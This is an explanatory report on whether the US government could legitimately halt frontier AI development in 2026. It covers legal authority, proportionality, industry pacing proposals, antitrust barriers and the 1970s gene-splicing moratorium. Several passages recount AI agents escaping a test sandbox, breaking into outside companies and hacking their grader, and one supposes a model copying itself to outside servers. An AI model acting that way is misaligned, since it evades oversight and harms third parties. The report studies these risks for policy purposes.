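# Whether a government could legitimately halt advanced AI development if developers do not agree a common safety standard

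## What a halt is and what would make it legitimate

Whether a government may order companies to stop developing their most advanced AI systems became a practical question in the United States in 2026. In September the heads of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). By early December they had not agreed on a common safety standard, meaning one set of tests, limits and safeguards that they all accept and outsiders can check. Six companies have promised the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls a month later. These pledges are voluntary, and the standards are internal to each company (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). No US statute expressly lets the government stop a company from training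 a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Three proposals in Congress, described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would let officials block dangerous models, but none is law.

A halt is a binding order to stop training a model, using it inside the company, releasing it, or keeping it available. A moratorium is a halt with a stated end date or a stated condition for ending it. A request is neither, even if it puts pressure on the developer. For example, the Trump administration reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger its release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organisations, according to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

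### Where a government can stop a model

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, thousands of specialised chips run for months and adjust the weights until the network predicts its training data well. Further rounds, called post-training, train it to follow instructions and do particular kinds of work. The developer (the company or laboratory that trains the model) can then run it, and its own staff are usually the first users. The developer may later release the model to customers, who can use it for as long as the developer keeps it available.

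*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sorts the powers a halt needs by technical activity, into limits on training, post-training and inference (running a finished model). An order, however, has to specify who is bound by it and what they must not do. On that basis, a halt can apply at four points: training, internal use, release and continued access.

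An order to stop training can go to the developer, to the operator of the data centre that houses the chips, or to the companies that make and sell them. The order usually has to target a proxy for dangerous development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats a direct ban as unworkable for now, because people understand the dangers too poorly, and targets large training runs instead, which are hard to hide. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists power draw, heat and network traffic as clues to what a data centre is doing. They are less reliable for telling whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one, and the draft would allow restrictions on the connections between chips to keep the two uses separate.

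Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check compliance, from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programmes. They expect that cheats could get round the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress. But their test is demanding because it assumes states determined to deceive each other. A government supervising companies on its own territory can send inspectors, and Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to periodic inspections of data centres.

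Small experiments are much harder to police. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group whose staff have drafted plans for a global halt, calls that quantity effectively undetectable. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers still need big runs to test them. But a ban on big runs alone would let small experiments continue, and the first big run after the ban would start with better methods. An order against training new models from scratch could also leave much of the progress unaffected, because the International AI Safety Report found that gains in capability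 come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that develops it. To halt internal use, a government would in practice have to order the developer to stop, because nobody else controls what its staff do with the model. Staff often work with fewer safeguards than customers get, sometimes using "helpful-only" versions designed to comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission to launch training runs. Much of this work goes into the next model. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that each version of Claude might soon build its successor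 without human involvement (Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). A government that banned release but allowed internal use would not stop developers from using their models to build new ones.

Outsiders see very little of how companies use their models internally. A released model attracts user reports, independent tests and press coverage, but the public knows about an internal model only through what the company discloses. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. But Kwon and Casper find that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act defines how extensive the use must be or gives the state an independent way to verify the summaries companies file. Closer supervision has precedents. Scher points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission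 has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

A developer can release a model as a hosted service, which keeps the weights on servers it controls, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Either way, an order to halt release goes to the developer, and compliance is easy to see because a general release is public. Quietly supplying a few favoured customers would be harder to catch. Few people depend on a model before its release, so delaying it usually causes less disruption than withdrawing it later. For open-weight models, the period before release is also the last chance to prevent distribution. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, points out that nobody can recall such a model, and would therefore have any required evaluation take place before publication.

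An order to end continued access therefore works fully only for hosted models, which the developer can switch off. Users notice at once, as they did when a Commerce Department letter led Anthropic to take two Claude models offline in June 2026. The weights remain on the servers, however, and staff can keep using the model unless the order also covers them. Halts on release and access are the easiest to police but do the least to slow development. Internal use is the hardest to see, and Anthropic's warnings about self-improving systems apply most directly to it.

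### Legality and legitimacy

A halt is legal if existing law gives the government the power to impose it. US law probably does not give the government the power to order a halt to training. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) concluded that comprehensive oversight, including licences for creating frontier models, would likely require substantial new legislation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Would it even be constitutional to pause AI* finds no clear power to stop AI development in the president's emergency powers or in the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Mark and Scher (2025) say in *Governing AI R&D* that emergency law may nonetheless apply to dangerous AI in a true emergency, but they also expect courts to require an act of Congress before an agency can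 run a standing approval system.

Whether a halt is legal also depends on what the government tries to stop. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably does not cover model weights, and that courts would probably permit a licensing system for releases. Classifying AI research as secret would be far harder to defend because it would be a classic prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it occurs. Courts accept such orders only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

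A use of power is legitimate if it is justified to those subject to it, which takes more than legality. Suppose the Commerce Department sends a developer an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item, in this case a model that finds flaws in software. Even if a court would uphold the letter, the order protects nobody if freely downloadable models find the same flaws. The developer and its customers would then bear a loss for no reason they could be expected to accept. Maldonado would require the government to show that a capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems before it restricts an American hosted model.

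Suppose a model in training breaks out of its test environment and starts copying itself to outside servers. The developer refuses to stop the run, and the president orders the data centre to cut the power, though no statute authorises this. The reasons are good, and even the company's rivals might endorse them, but the order is still unlawful. People who accept it also accept that a president may close a business on personal judgement, and the next such order may rest on worse facts. Legality is therefore one of people's reasons for obeying. The others must come from evidence, fair procedure and any arguments philosophers can give for coercion.

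### Proportionality

Proportionality is the requirement that a measure serve a proper aim, be no harsher than needed and do more good than harm. Courts in Germany, Canada and the European Union apply it as a sequence of tests. American courts have no general doctrine of that name, but they ask similar questions when, for example, the government restricts speech. A court could apply such tests to an order to withdraw a hosted model issued because users had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around the model's safeguards, and could make it write attack software.

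A halt order must first have a proper aim, such as protecting third parties from cyberattack, rather than an improper one, such as punishing a company for its politics. It must also advance that aim, which it does not do if attackers can quickly get the same help from another model.

A court would then compare the order with milder measures. Maldonado describes a series of these, starting with officials telling the company about the jailbreak in confidence and giving it a fixed time to repair its safeguards and verify the repair. If that fails, they escalate in steps short of a blackout, such as extra safeguards on the dangerous behaviour or restricted access to the most capable models. A milder measure counts against the order only if it would protect people about as well, so giving the company a month to write a patch is not an alternative if criminals are already using the jailbreak. Maldonado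 also makes an exception for a credible risk of catastrophic harm. Much of the argument over halting frontier training is about whether that exception applies, because supporters of a halt think the risk is already credible and many opponents do not.

The remaining test weighs the order's benefits against its drawbacks. The benefit is the harm that the order prevents, which may be far smaller than the whole danger. If a halt would lower the chance of some disaster from 3% to 2%, only the one percentage point counts in its favour. These figures are invented. There are no agreed figures for frontier AI, so a government would have to defend its order across a range of estimates. One drawback is that users lose a service. The model is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses, and some of those users are defenders who were using it to find and fix the same flaws that attackers could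 exploit. Maldonado adds that buyers will hesitate before relying on American models again.

Enforcement also counts against a halt. The measures Scher lists for verifying a ban on research include monitoring software on employees' devices, sting operations and polygraphs, and Baker and colleagues warn that verification without guardrails could compromise sensitive information and centralise power. A halt on research and training might need a lot of this verification for as long as it lasted, while an order against release needs little.

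### Six questions to ask of any halt

These requirements yield six questions that apply equally to a laboratory technique, a steel mill and an AI model.

1. Did a law authorise the halt? An old statute that officials stretch to fit a new danger is weaker authority than one that legislators passed with the danger in view.

2. What danger to third parties had anyone shown? The evidence has to concern people who did not choose the risk, and somebody other than the government has to be able to examine it.

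3. Had the parties tried private agreement, and why did it fail? Rivals who all want limits but cannot trust each other to keep them have a problem that an order can solve. Rivals who disagree about whether the danger exists have a different problem, and an order overrules one side of it. A legislature can prepare for either outcome with a fallback rule, an official rule that applies if private parties fail to agree or their agreement is inadequate.

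4. Would a milder measure have done? For an AI model this includes a narrower order at the same stopping point, such as access for vetted users only, and also an order at a different one.

5. Could those affected learn the reasons and appeal? Maldonado asks for written notice, a chance to respond and repair, defined timelines and a path of appeal. Officials may have good grounds not to publish the details of a jailbreak, but they can still show them to the company and to a judge.

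6. What would end it? A date, or a condition that someone can test, makes the halt a moratorium. "Until it is safe" leaves the decision with the official who gave the order.

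## How AI developers tried to agree on limits in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call openly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It made the call at the end of *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic had not reached that point, but that it could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

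Some of their evidence is public. The length of the tasks that models can complete on their own had been doubling roughly every four months, from software jobs that take a person four minutes in March 2024 to 12-hour jobs two years later. Other evidence comes from inside Anthropic, which took 129 moments when one of its researchers had sent a work session in an unproductive direction, showed Claude models the work up to then and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The Internet Governance Project, in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), disputed the larger fear that self-improving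 software would lead to an autonomous and all-powerful system.

Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but it did not promise to stop. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Favaro and Clark admitted that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. In *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, the Council on Foreign Relations described the proposal as an extremely complex process of arms control. A company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thought this would achieve much less because it would mainly change which developer was ahead.

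### The July breach and the petition

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They had broken into at least two outside companies: Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. Axios reported that the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

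Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later described the agents as a swarm whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worries about a swarm with the same aims and greater abilities. He conceded that the breach hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, so it is better evidence of what badly trained agents will try than of how much harm they can do. Still, the victims were outsiders who had not chosen the risk, and Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

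About a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by early August, and Axios later counted more than 1,200. The signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, said that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

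The letter was a request for tools, so people could sign it without agreeing on a limit. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to fill this gap by proposing domestic rules. They used "pacing" to mean moderating when AI above a specified capability level arrives in a given jurisdiction. They argued that slowing American companies first would also slow Chinese companies, because the Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and less to steal.

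### Amodei's plan and the replies

In June, Amodei had proposed giving the government the power to block dangerous models. In the September essay, Amodei went further and asked companies themselves to slow down. Amodei attributed this change of mind to the Hugging Face breach and to how quickly AI had advanced since the summer as it took over more of the work of building its successors. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

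In the essay, Amodei also answers an old objection to slowing down, that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. He thought this a fair objection in 2023, when models could hardly act in the world. He compared studying alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend) in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can now study these behaviours directly. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

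The plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its training processes as well as its finished models. Developers in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination in the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Pacing would mean that companies took enough time to make their models safe and that third parties confirmed it, but it would not mean halting training.

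The essay appeared at 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September. An hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. That evening Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details still needed work. Berkowitz also reported that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, their call was just another bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to control.

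Altman agreed, specifying that AI progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, because safety work and monitoring take time and money. Days earlier, OpenAI had said it would work with other frontier developers with or without government support. Unlike the others, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

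### A limit measured by perplexity

To set a common limit, developers need something to measure. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

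loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and

perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability sets a minimum perplexity that models may not go below for now.

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet a particular milestone. Pachocki also published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, and acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agreed that this was a real disadvantage and thought perplexity a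 good candidate for one of the measurements. Mowshowitz also quoted a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This person doubted that perplexity was exactly right for pacing but preferred it to counting computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

OpenAI's figures show why the question became urgent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to data from 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. If developers had set limits 0.05 apart in loss (an invented spacing), a company would have had more than two years to improve its safeguards between one limit and the next at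 the old rate, but only about four months at the new one. However, the second line is based on less than a year of models and on one company's code.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned the idea into a public proposal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarised it as a call for AI companies to agree on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) may become, with safeguards required before each step up. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued that keeping people in control was a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Downes (2026), in a commentary under the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a rising limit can still hold a company back for months, but only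 if the safeguards test is fixed in advance and someone other than the company decides whether the company has passed.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss describes a model before post-training, so it misses much of what makes the model capable. It does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results in work such as writing code or solving science problems.

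A developer could therefore stay within the limit and build a much stronger model through reinforcement learning. Kaplan expected a limit on loss to push companies in that direction. A company could also easily game the measure, for example by leaving out training data that resembles the test text, so that its model scored worse than its general ability warranted. The companies do not yet have a common test text, and OpenAI's private code can hardly serve as one for its rivals.

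Kaplan's objections to using loss as the only measure are strong, but Pachocki had proposed using other measurements too, so the two companies' positions are closer than they first appear. The obvious alternative, a limit on training compute, also has problems. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a limit set at that level would have missed them.

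### What the developers have agreed

The companies have agreed on very little that would hold back a model, although the four biggest laboratories say that progress should be slower. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Altman had said that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September six companies joined President Trump in an accord on "super intelligence", which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia took part in the White House meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and the administration was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. Basu (2026),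 in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and Meta could accept them without accepting a slowdown.

Every measure that would limit capability is still a proposal, including the perplexity limits, Amodei's "speed limits" against full recursive self-improvement, and any deal with China.

Anthropic's position on pauses is also hard to determine. In its June essay, the company asked for the option of a temporary pause. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. These views are compatible, since a company can want the option to pause without wanting to use it now. But a competitor deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's offer would want to know what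 would make the company pause.

Others dispute whether the companies should set the limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. An agreement that preserves the current ranking benefits the leading companies, which gives outsiders a reason to distrust terms those companies write, though it does not show that the danger is invented. There is also some evidence that the companies are sincere. OpenAI published data that helps its competitors, and Altman said the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

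### Why each developer gains by racing

Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better if they both cooperated than if neither did, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Suppose there are only two developers, A and B, and each must either pause or race. The invented numbers below represent how much each developer values an outcome, considering profit, safety and market position. A's value comes first.

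| | B pauses | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Developers A and B both prefer a joint pause, worth 3 to each, to a race, worth 1 to each. But if B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and the same is true of B, so both race and get 1 each. This can happen even if neither is reckless or dishonest about the danger.

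A penalty can change the result. Suppose an inspector has a three-in-four chance of catching a developer that races, and a developer that is caught loses 4. The expected penalty is 3. Racing against a developer that pauses is now worth 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from pausing. Racing against a developer that races is worth 1 − 3 = −2, less than the 0 from pausing. Each developer now does best by pausing, whatever the other does.

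If enforcement is weak and the inspector catches only three cheats in eight, the expected penalty drops to 1.5. Racing against a developer that pauses is then worth 3.5, still more than the 3 from pausing, but racing against one that also races is worth −0.5, which is less than pausing would give. Each developer therefore does best by doing the opposite of the other, so one races and accepts the fine as a business expense while the other pauses and stays behind.

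Verification can work without any fine if a developer may resume as soon as it catches the other cheating. Take a pause that should last a year. Suppose that A cheats and B finds out after a fraction d of the year, then starts racing too. A gets the high value of 5 until then and the ordinary racing value of 1 afterwards:

5d + 1(1 − d) = 1 + 4d.

Cheating yields more than the 3 from an honest pause only if d, the number of years before it is found, is greater than one half, so inspectors who reliably find cheating within six months would be enough to make the pause hold. Anthropic's offer to pause if others verifiably do rests on this logic.

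But the calculation assumes that A loses its advantage once B resumes, and Anthropic thinks it might not, since whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. If A's head start makes the rest of the year worth 2 instead of 1, A gains by cheating if it stays hidden for more than four months. If the head start makes the rest worth 3, A gains however quickly B discovers the cheating. Recursive self-improvement makes a head start more valuable because a small lead could grow by itself, so the faster AI can improve AI, the sooner inspectors must find a violation.

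Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to check whether companies are pacing their AI development. Each company would log all its computing work in hours of chip time, sort it by purpose, and publish the share used for each. In their example, a company that is not pacing uses 66% of its computing power for research to make models more capable, while one that is pacing uses 20% for this and 51% to serve customers. They think the basic method would fail if companies tried to cheat, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported using 20% for this research could actually be using 26%. The method would be useful for checking a slowdown but poor for checking a complete stop, because important small experiments might fit within the error.

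The table also assumes that both developers want a joint pause. A company that thinks the danger is small may value a race at 3 and a joint pause at 1. Verification would not persuade it to pause, because it does not want the deal even if everyone keeps to it. Only a penalty would make it stop, and whoever imposed it would be overruling the company's judgement. Zuckerberg's opposition suggests that Meta may be in this position.

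Developers outside the agreement are another difficulty. If two American companies pause and a Chinese one does not, the pause may be worth less than 3 to them, and eventually less than racing. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only for as long as the American lead over China allows.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Conditional promises, inspections and penalties would help rivals trust each other, but a plaintiff could also use them as evidence of an illegal agreement.

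Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, which means no justification is considered. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause looks like a limit on output, because rivals would promise each other not to build or sell new products. The university biologists who paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 were not withholding products in this way.

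The developers' exposure depends on the design. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model fails, its developer stops work on it. Other developers receive a warning and stop work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the capability and find ways to contain it, and work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes a developer stop. The table shows the developers' exposure under each version, following Felstead's analysis.

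| Version | What makes a developer stop | Exposure under section 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because no agreement exists |
| Pausing agreement | A promise to the other developers | High, because a court may call it a limit on output and condemn it per se |
| Mutual auditor | Its own contract with an auditor that all the developers use | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still cuts another's output |
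| Legal requirement | A statute | Little or none, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The second and third versions come closest to solving the problem in the payoff table without a statute. The first is legally safe because it contains no commitment, which also leaves each developer free to race. Felstead says the real quagmire is that the commitments, notices, checks and consequences that would make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Anthropic's public offer is only a statement of what the company expects to do. If a rival replied by accepting the same conditions, the exchange would begin to look like a contract.

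A developer might hope to avoid the per se rule and persuade a court that safety justifies the restraint. The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' association had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not ask judges to decide that it was too dangerous in their industry. AI developers who say that competition drives them to take risks would be making a similar argument.

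The engineers suppressed all bidding permanently, while a pause after a failed test would affect particular models until they met a threshold. The engineers' clients could also ask about quality before they signed a contract, whereas most of the people whom a runaway AI system might hurt have never dealt with its developer. Felstead thinks a court might treat monitored pauses more leniently for reasons like these. But a company's lawyers have to advise before any court has ruled. They must consider years of litigation, damages of three times the actual loss, class actions, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, whom a friendly Justice Department cannot restrain. These risks can prevent an agreement that a court would have upheld.

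*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He is right to the extent that a company can invite evaluators in, publish its loss curve or delay its own model without anyone's permission. Pachocki's version of the perplexity limits, in which each company adopts them individually, also seems designed to comply with antitrust law. But in the payoff table, these are the moves of a developer that pauses and hopes its rivals will too. They can build trust, and may be enough for a modest slowdown that puts a company at little disadvantage, but they do not protect a company that stops for six months against a rival that carries on.

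### How the government could clear the way

The quickest remedy is guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which share enforcement of federal antitrust law. They have opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked them to protect joint work on AI safety. The agencies could say when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason instead of condemning it per se. That would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it would not bind courts, private plaintiffs or the states.

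Section 708 of the Defense Production Act goes further by allowing the president to authorise voluntary agreements between companies that competition law might otherwise forbid. The president must first find conditions that may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. The attorney general must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose, and federal officials chair the meetings. Companies that keep to the approved terms have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic.

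A pause would be an unusual use of this power, since that agreement was meant to get more goods to people and a pause would delay new AI models. But the statute's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and an administration could argue that this covers slowing the development of models capable of breaking into computer networks. Opponents could reply that Congress meant to strengthen industry, not restrain it. Unlike the emergency orders discussed in the previous section, a section 708 agreement is voluntary and would not restrain a company that refused to join. It would suit companies that want a joint pause but fear a lawsuit.

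A statute could deal with that company as well. Felstead argues that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress required developers to stop once their models crossed specified thresholds, and considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely soon. Congress could also pass a narrow exemption and let developers set the limits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion has a basis, because companies allowed to decide jointly when to release models could also use their meetings to protect prices or shut out newcomers. Felstead also rejects a general exemption. Section 708 addresses part of the worry by having officials attend the meetings, but it depends on their willingness to say no.

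The government controls all of these remedies, since agencies write the guidance, the president makes the finding under section 708, and Congress passes the statutes. If the government leaves the law unchanged and then orders a halt because the developers failed to agree, they can answer that it helped cause the failure. Their lawyers had good reason to advise against the kind of agreement most likely to hold, and allowing one would have been a milder measure than a halt.

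Antitrust law does not explain why Meta opposes a slowdown or why OpenAI and Anthropic have not settled on a measure, and permission to coordinate would not bring Chinese developers into the agreement. But offering legal cover would be an easy way to find out how much the law contributes to the failure to agree. If the developers still did not agree once they could do so without legal risk, the government could no longer be blamed for obstructing them.

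## How biologists paused gene-splicing research in the 1970s

In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to stop some of their own gene-splicing experiments before the work had harmed anyone. AI developers have so far only discussed such a step, and Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, asked whether AI leaders could take it. The biologists' agreement held, but in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of this research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), on behalf of residents whom the scientists had not consulted.

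### What the scientists feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different organisms. By the early 1970s, scientists could cut DNA at chosen points with restriction enzymes, proteins that bacteria use against foreign DNA. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends, which let a fragment from one organism attach to a fragment from another. A researcher could splice a piece of frog DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*. Each time the bacterium divided, it copied the frog DNA too.

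*E. coli* lives in the human gut, where it can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Scientists feared that a laboratory strain carrying a dangerous gene could infect a worker, spread outside the laboratory and pass the gene on. The alarm began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a planned experiment at a summer course. She intended to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that the instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Mertz gave up the experiment, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). But by 1973 other researchers had got frog DNA to replicate in *E. coli*, and scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider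 the dangers.

### From a letter to grant conditions

On 26 July 1974, the journal *Science* published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), now known as the Berg letter. Its eleven signatories asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The signatories asked only for care in splicing ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

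The signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause. Historians usually call it a moratorium, although nobody ordered it.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists attended, with a few lawyers and journalists. The scientists had to decide whether to end the pause, and agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

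| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Copying DNA from a frog or another cold-blooded animal | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from a mammal | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, bacteria that grow poorly outside it |
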